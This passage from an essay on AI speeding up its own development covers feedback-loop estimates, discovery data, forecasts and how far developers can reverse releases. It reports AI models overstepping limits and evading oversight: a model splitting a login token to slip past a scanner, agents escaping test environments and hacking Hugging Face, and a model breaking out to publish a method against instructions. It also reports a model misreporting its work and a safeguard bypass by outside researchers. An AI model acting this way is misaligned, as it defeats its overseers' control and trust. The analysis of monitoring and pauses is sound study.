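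A loop below the threshold can still produce very fast progress. At a strength of 0.8, the steady pace is five times what it would be without the loop, and at 0.9 it is ten times.

### Naam's estimate

In the same month, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. He expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, but does not expect a sudden explosion soon.

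He doesn't confirm Cunningham and colleagues' result fully independently, because his chart of the loop's strength links to a paper from the Elasticity Institute, to which they all belong, as its model. His figure differs from theirs by no more than their own uncertainty. As the table shows, giving human work a third of the weight lowers the loop's strength from 0.56 to 0.19.

Much of Naam's wider case rests on data from OpenAI. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November summary of the debate by the blog that published his essay, lists his main arguments:

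- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress will take exponentially more computing and money.
- AI progress as a whole had not yet accelerated.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas lean toward the same view, according to Noahpinion. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs alone do not rule out a self-sustaining loop.

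METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks after Naam's essay, is the strongest evidence against his estimate. His figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for the loop would make steady progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, compared with the 1.6 that METR's figures imply. If AI's contribution at Anthropic is anywhere near METR's central guess and it lasts, the loop there is probably stronger than Naam thinks. But METR's split between AI and other causes may be largely guesswork, and Anthropic may have got a one-off boost from its first really capable coding agents.

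The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects on different grounds. Noahpinion reports that he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. He argues that in both fields, computers can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. He calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work each week.

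With Davidson and Houlden's median value for the returns to parallel labour, fifty times the work would make progress only a little over three times as fast. Patel's comparison with mathematics is harder to dismiss, but it needs evidence that discoveries in AI research are speeding up in the same way.

### Discoveries anyone can count

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for signs of faster discovery in public records, where they should show up whether or not anyone credits AI. It compares discoveries in computer security, mathematics and optimisation. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR checked their work but expects that some mistakes remain.

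Reports of security flaws have risen sharply:

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

In OpenSSL and cURL, most of the extra reports credit AI or come from AI security companies. Only 1.3 per cent of Microsoft's do, though people may have used AI without saying so. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly, perhaps because exploitation often comes months or years after discovery.

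Mathematics has probably sped up too, but the change is harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main online archive of mathematics papers nearly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, so METR also looked at well-known lists of unsolved problems. Mathematicians using AI resolved three of the listed problems in 2026. Solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős have also become more frequent, but the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain.

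Optimisation is the closest of the three to improving AI, and METR found no clear acceleration there. It examined seven records, including these:

- Stockfish, the chess engine, still gains about 50 rating points a year. Its developers credit a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster.
- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, became 13 per cent faster in 2022 and 0.6 per cent faster in 2025. It had no 2026 release to measure yet.
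- In a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent. Earlier records had fallen by similar amounts.
- The NanoGPT speedrun had five contributions credited to AI, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. Records have fallen more regularly since September 2025, possibly because of AI use that nobody reported.

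An experiment on NanoGPT described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests one reason. An AI agent made its first improvements cheaply, but its gains had roughly levelled off by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. Improvements by human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run, so a different agent or a second run might do better.

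METR offers other explanations for the missing improvements. Companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million of AI use for that purpose. AI may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others. Or the improvements may exist inside AI companies, which have good reason to keep them secret. Anthropic also restricts how much Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders develop frontier models.

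The public record is evidence against a general surge in optimisation up to August 2026. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, which have the best models, the most computing power and the strongest incentives. If secrecy is hiding a surge there, the gains should eventually show up in released models that cost less to train for the same ability.

### Forecasts before and after the Anthropic data

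In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) whether AI progress would triple in speed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures progress by effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better algorithms. Progress would count as having tripled in speed if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

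The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' rose only to 20.5. Supposing that AI had outperformed people at day-long tasks made little difference, because many already expected that by 2027. The sample was tiny, and only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science.

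Later measurements make a tripling look more likely than it did then, though it has not happened. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), cites METR's assessment that the scores of Anthropic's models used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rise by about 29. Growth figures in Cunningham and colleagues imply that effective compute used to grow about 13-fold a year, which their model converts into about 17 ECI points, so a tripling would mean about 50 points a year. If Anthropic's version of the index has the same scale, the company's current rate is a little more than half of that. It would have to average 50 points a year over two years, starting no later than the beginning of 2027.

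Other forecasts are about automation. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. This is not directly a forecast of speed, since the successor could take longer to build than its predecessor did. Anthropic's automation index rose during 2026, which is consistent with Clark's forecast, though the company's staff still supervised the work. In February 2026, before most of that year's data came out, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple eight-parameter model to predict that AI would do 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032.

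Todd was more doubtful earlier in 2026. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. He also suspected that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos's strong results. METR later became confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, which weakens that explanation.

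The largest revision came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Its forecasts use the milestone of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50 per cent. Eli Lifland recalls that his median was around 2030, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

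After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the milestone would probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their estimates of the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one METR reported only about a 4 per cent chance.

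A surprise of that size is a good reason to revise a forecast, but moving the date by a year or more relies a lot on one heavily redacted assessment of one company. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubt that these would change the main conclusions. thezvi also expects rapid progress, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He argues that forecasters should have made a large part of the revision months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own pace.

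Paul Christiano, who made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in 2018, has also become more alarmed. thezvi reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take control within 6 to 12 months. Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output, so faster progress inside a few laboratories doesn't by itself refute his 2018 case.

The date of full automation depends heavily on how fast AI's contribution is growing, and METR's assessment measures that growth less well than the current pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to forecast the automation of coding from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from this factor, so that no help counts as zero, and assume the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate.

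Applying the method to research as a whole, with invented doubling times, shows that the doubling time matters more than the initial speed-up. Suppose research starts at 1.7 times its normal speed. If the part above 1, here 0.7, doubles every six months, research is 12 times as fast after two years, but only 3.8 times as fast if it doubles every year. Starting from 1.3 instead, with the six-month doubling, delays every later milestone by only about seven months.

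## What developers can and cannot reverse

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training and cancelled the release of a new model. The US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its release. These actions temporarily cut off users' access and delayed research, but neither company gave up any capability.

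### What each kind of reversal leaves behind

Withdrawing access is the quickest way for a company to reverse a model's release. The weights stay on its servers, so it can restore access almost as quickly. Customers keep everything the model has already written for them, including text that a rival could use as training data.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, also removes whatever the model has learned since. As with the self-editing agents, the longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more useful work developers lose by returning to a version without it. They therefore have a strong reason to keep the newest version and try to train the fault out of it.

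Deleting a model's weights destroys only a small part of the work behind it, because most research compute goes into experiments. Final training takes roughly a tenth of research compute, so a company that kept its code, data and experimental results could rebuild the model with about that much. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, the rebuild would take only a third as much compute a year later.

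A company loses the least by stopping a training run, because it can save a checkpoint and resume from it later. It loses only time, and less of that if its staff and chips have other useful work to do.

### Withdrawals and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, then restored limited access.

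In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), while the largest planned runs stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

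The new safeguards may slow OpenAI down more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If a fixed stock of chips ran only monitored models, it would do about a sixth less work (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83), a loss of two months' work over a year. The real loss is probably smaller, since OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way.

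The second training pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

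In late September, OpenAI also canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, and less reliable when describing what it had done. OpenAI kept the underlying model and continued refining it.

Cancelling one release did little to hold back the feedback loop. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was nearly two months after the cancellation. Customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than they would have under the planned October launch. The new model beat the earlier GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 per cent on a test of AI agents at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI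 представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

A US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

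Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

| Case | What the developer reversed | For how long | What happened to the capability |
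|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Access | Undisclosed | Kept, with further training |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | Pace | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run | Kept |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Pace, and internal access | 11 days | Kept |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned public access | Permanently, with a successor about seven weeks later | Kept for further training |
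| Claude Fable 5 | Access, by government order | 19 days | Kept, with stricter filtering |

All of these reversals were possible because the companies controlled the machines that ran the models. They are weak evidence about what would happen if a model copied its weights to somebody else's computers.

### Removing one ability

Fable 5's classifiers control who can use a dangerous ability, but the ability remains in the weights because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. A developer who wanted to remove that one ability and keep the rest of the model would need another method.

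Researchers have tried to remove knowledge from a model's weights, which they call unlearning. Models often forget skills by accident during further training, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that deliberate unlearning left much of the knowledge in place. They made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models also regained most of their accuracy on the other facts, which were not in the retraining data.

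Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start works better than removing it later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models were far harder to teach that material afterwards than models that had gone through unlearning. The filtered models could still use the information if somebody put it in the prompt.

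Developers have to filter data before training, so filtering doesn't help with a model that already exists. They also have to know which data produces the ability they want to prevent. That may be feasible for a narrow set of facts about biology, but it would be much harder for skill at AI research, which draws on the same programming and mathematics that make a model useful.

### Why methods outlast models

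OpenAI's long-horizon model published a discovery that nobody could then take back. During a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, it developed a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment and then posted the method, called PowerCool, on the speedrun's public page.

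OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. It is cited in six successive world records, which cut the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which read the submission during an outside evaluation and built on it. By then OpenAI could have deleted its model and every copy of its code without removing PowerCool from the record-holding programs.

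A company can withdraw a model's weights more easily than a method, because it can keep the weights in a few places and count the copies. Everyone who has worked on a method remembers it and may take that knowledge to another job. The method also remains in the company's code, in any paper about it and in every system that uses it. Even if the company deletes its own copies, a rival can work the method out again, and knowing that it works helps the rival decide where to look. Secrecy slows this down, but the company still has to tell the staff who will use the method. A shortage of chips could make some methods less useful for a time, but people would still know how they work.

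Released weights are as hard to take back as methods. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't delete their copies or make them install a safer version. Users can also remove any outside filter and retrain the model, which is why the weakness of unlearning methods matters most for open models.

Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models gives a rough idea of how soon a gain appears in an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

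The four-month figure is a low estimate, because it counts an open model as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good. If the open model had to actually score higher, the average gap would be six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

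A capability that one company withdraws today will probably be available in an open model within about four to eight months, and perhaps sooner from another company. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 removed very little of the ability that had worried the government.

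The lag measures how long open models take to reach a similar overall score. They may use different methods to do so, so the lag doesn't show how quickly a particular secret method leaks. It could grow if leading developers published less or stopped others from training on their models' output.

### Relying on code that AI wrote

AI now writes most of the new code at Anthropic, and some people worry that this will make it harder to go back to working without AI. The argument runs roughly like this:

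1. AI produces code faster than people can read it.
2. Over time, fewer of a company's staff understand how its systems work.
3. If the company withdrew the AI, the staff would have to maintain code that none of them had written or studied.
4. Going back therefore becomes more expensive with every month of use.

The first step is well supported, since Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. If its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, they would need eight years to replace one year's output by hand at the old pace. Some programmers also seem unwilling to go back to working without AI, since METR had trouble recruiting developers who would do even part of their work that way.

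Developers may come to depend on their models more for security than for code. OpenAI expects its models will soon drive most of its security work, including defence against other models. A company that then went back to an older model would weaken its defences, while attackers could still use newer models.

However, code keeps running after the model that wrote it is no longer available. Nobody would need to rewrite all of it, and much of it may not be worth keeping. The company could also use an older model to maintain it. The government's order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), but it did not restrict the company's other models. Those employees had to go back to an older model overnight. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained the new classifier and restored Fable 5.

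That is a mild test, because the older models were only slightly weaker. OpenAI's pauses are also inconclusive. The company says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it attributes these to rebuilding its research environments and doesn't mention trouble with AI-written code.

I think the argument is plausible for going back to working without AI but weak for going back to last year's model. Companies could test this with drills. A team could spend a week fixing faults in AI-written software, first with an older model and then with none, and compare how long the fixes took with how long they usually take. Repeating the drill every six months would show whether going back was getting harder.

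### Pausing before a fast takeoff

The case for a pause rests on its being easier to reverse than a fast takeoff. Developers who pause and later decide they were too cautious can resume, having lost some time, but if they allow a fast takeoff and come to regret it, they may have no way to go back. This gives someone who is unsure which mistake is more likely a reason to favor a pause.

Faster AI progress makes faults harder to reverse because people need time to notice them. At the recent pace, a fault that takes 50 days to discover is probably still in the current model or the one before it. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every week, as it might late in a fast takeoff, it would double seven times in those 50 days, making the AI 128 times as efficient. By then, the company might have used the AI to rebuild most of its systems.

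By then, going back might also require the cooperation of systems that people no longer controlled. Powerful AI could copy itself to other computers, and its methods could spread to other developers, as PowerCool did. Nobody has seen this happen with an AI more capable than its developers, so the claim that a takeoff would be irreversible rests on argument. The incidents of 2026 only partly support it, because models escaped their restrictions but people stopped them.

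A pause isn't fully reversible either. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If every developer stopped training for a year while chip factories kept running, they would resume with more than three times as many chips, and progress could then be faster than it would have been without the pause. A pause that also limited chip production would avoid this but be harder to arrange.

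The most common objection to one company stopping is that its rivals will continue. This happened in August 2026, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed down just as Anthropic was saying that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. If one company stops, the takeoff may still happen, led by a less cautious company.

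How much of its lead a developer loses by pausing depends on how close its rivals are. In late April, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Opus 4.7 by about 3 points on Epoch AI's index, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 by about 8. If OpenAI had paused completely, a rival 3 points behind would have caught up in about 11 weeks if it improved by 15 points a year, or in under six weeks at 29 points a year, the rate recently reported for Anthropic. These figures are rough because the margins of error for GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 4.7 overlap. They still suggest that a leading company would be much more likely to keep its lead through an 11-day pause than through a six-month one.

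If the leader paused, its rivals would also slow down, because some of their progress comes from copying its methods and training on its models' output. They would still make progress, and a close rival with plenty of its own ideas would slow the least.

The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one company, but weaker against a short pause or a joint pause by the main developers. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said it would make sense to pace development. But Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and was promoting it as better than Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work.
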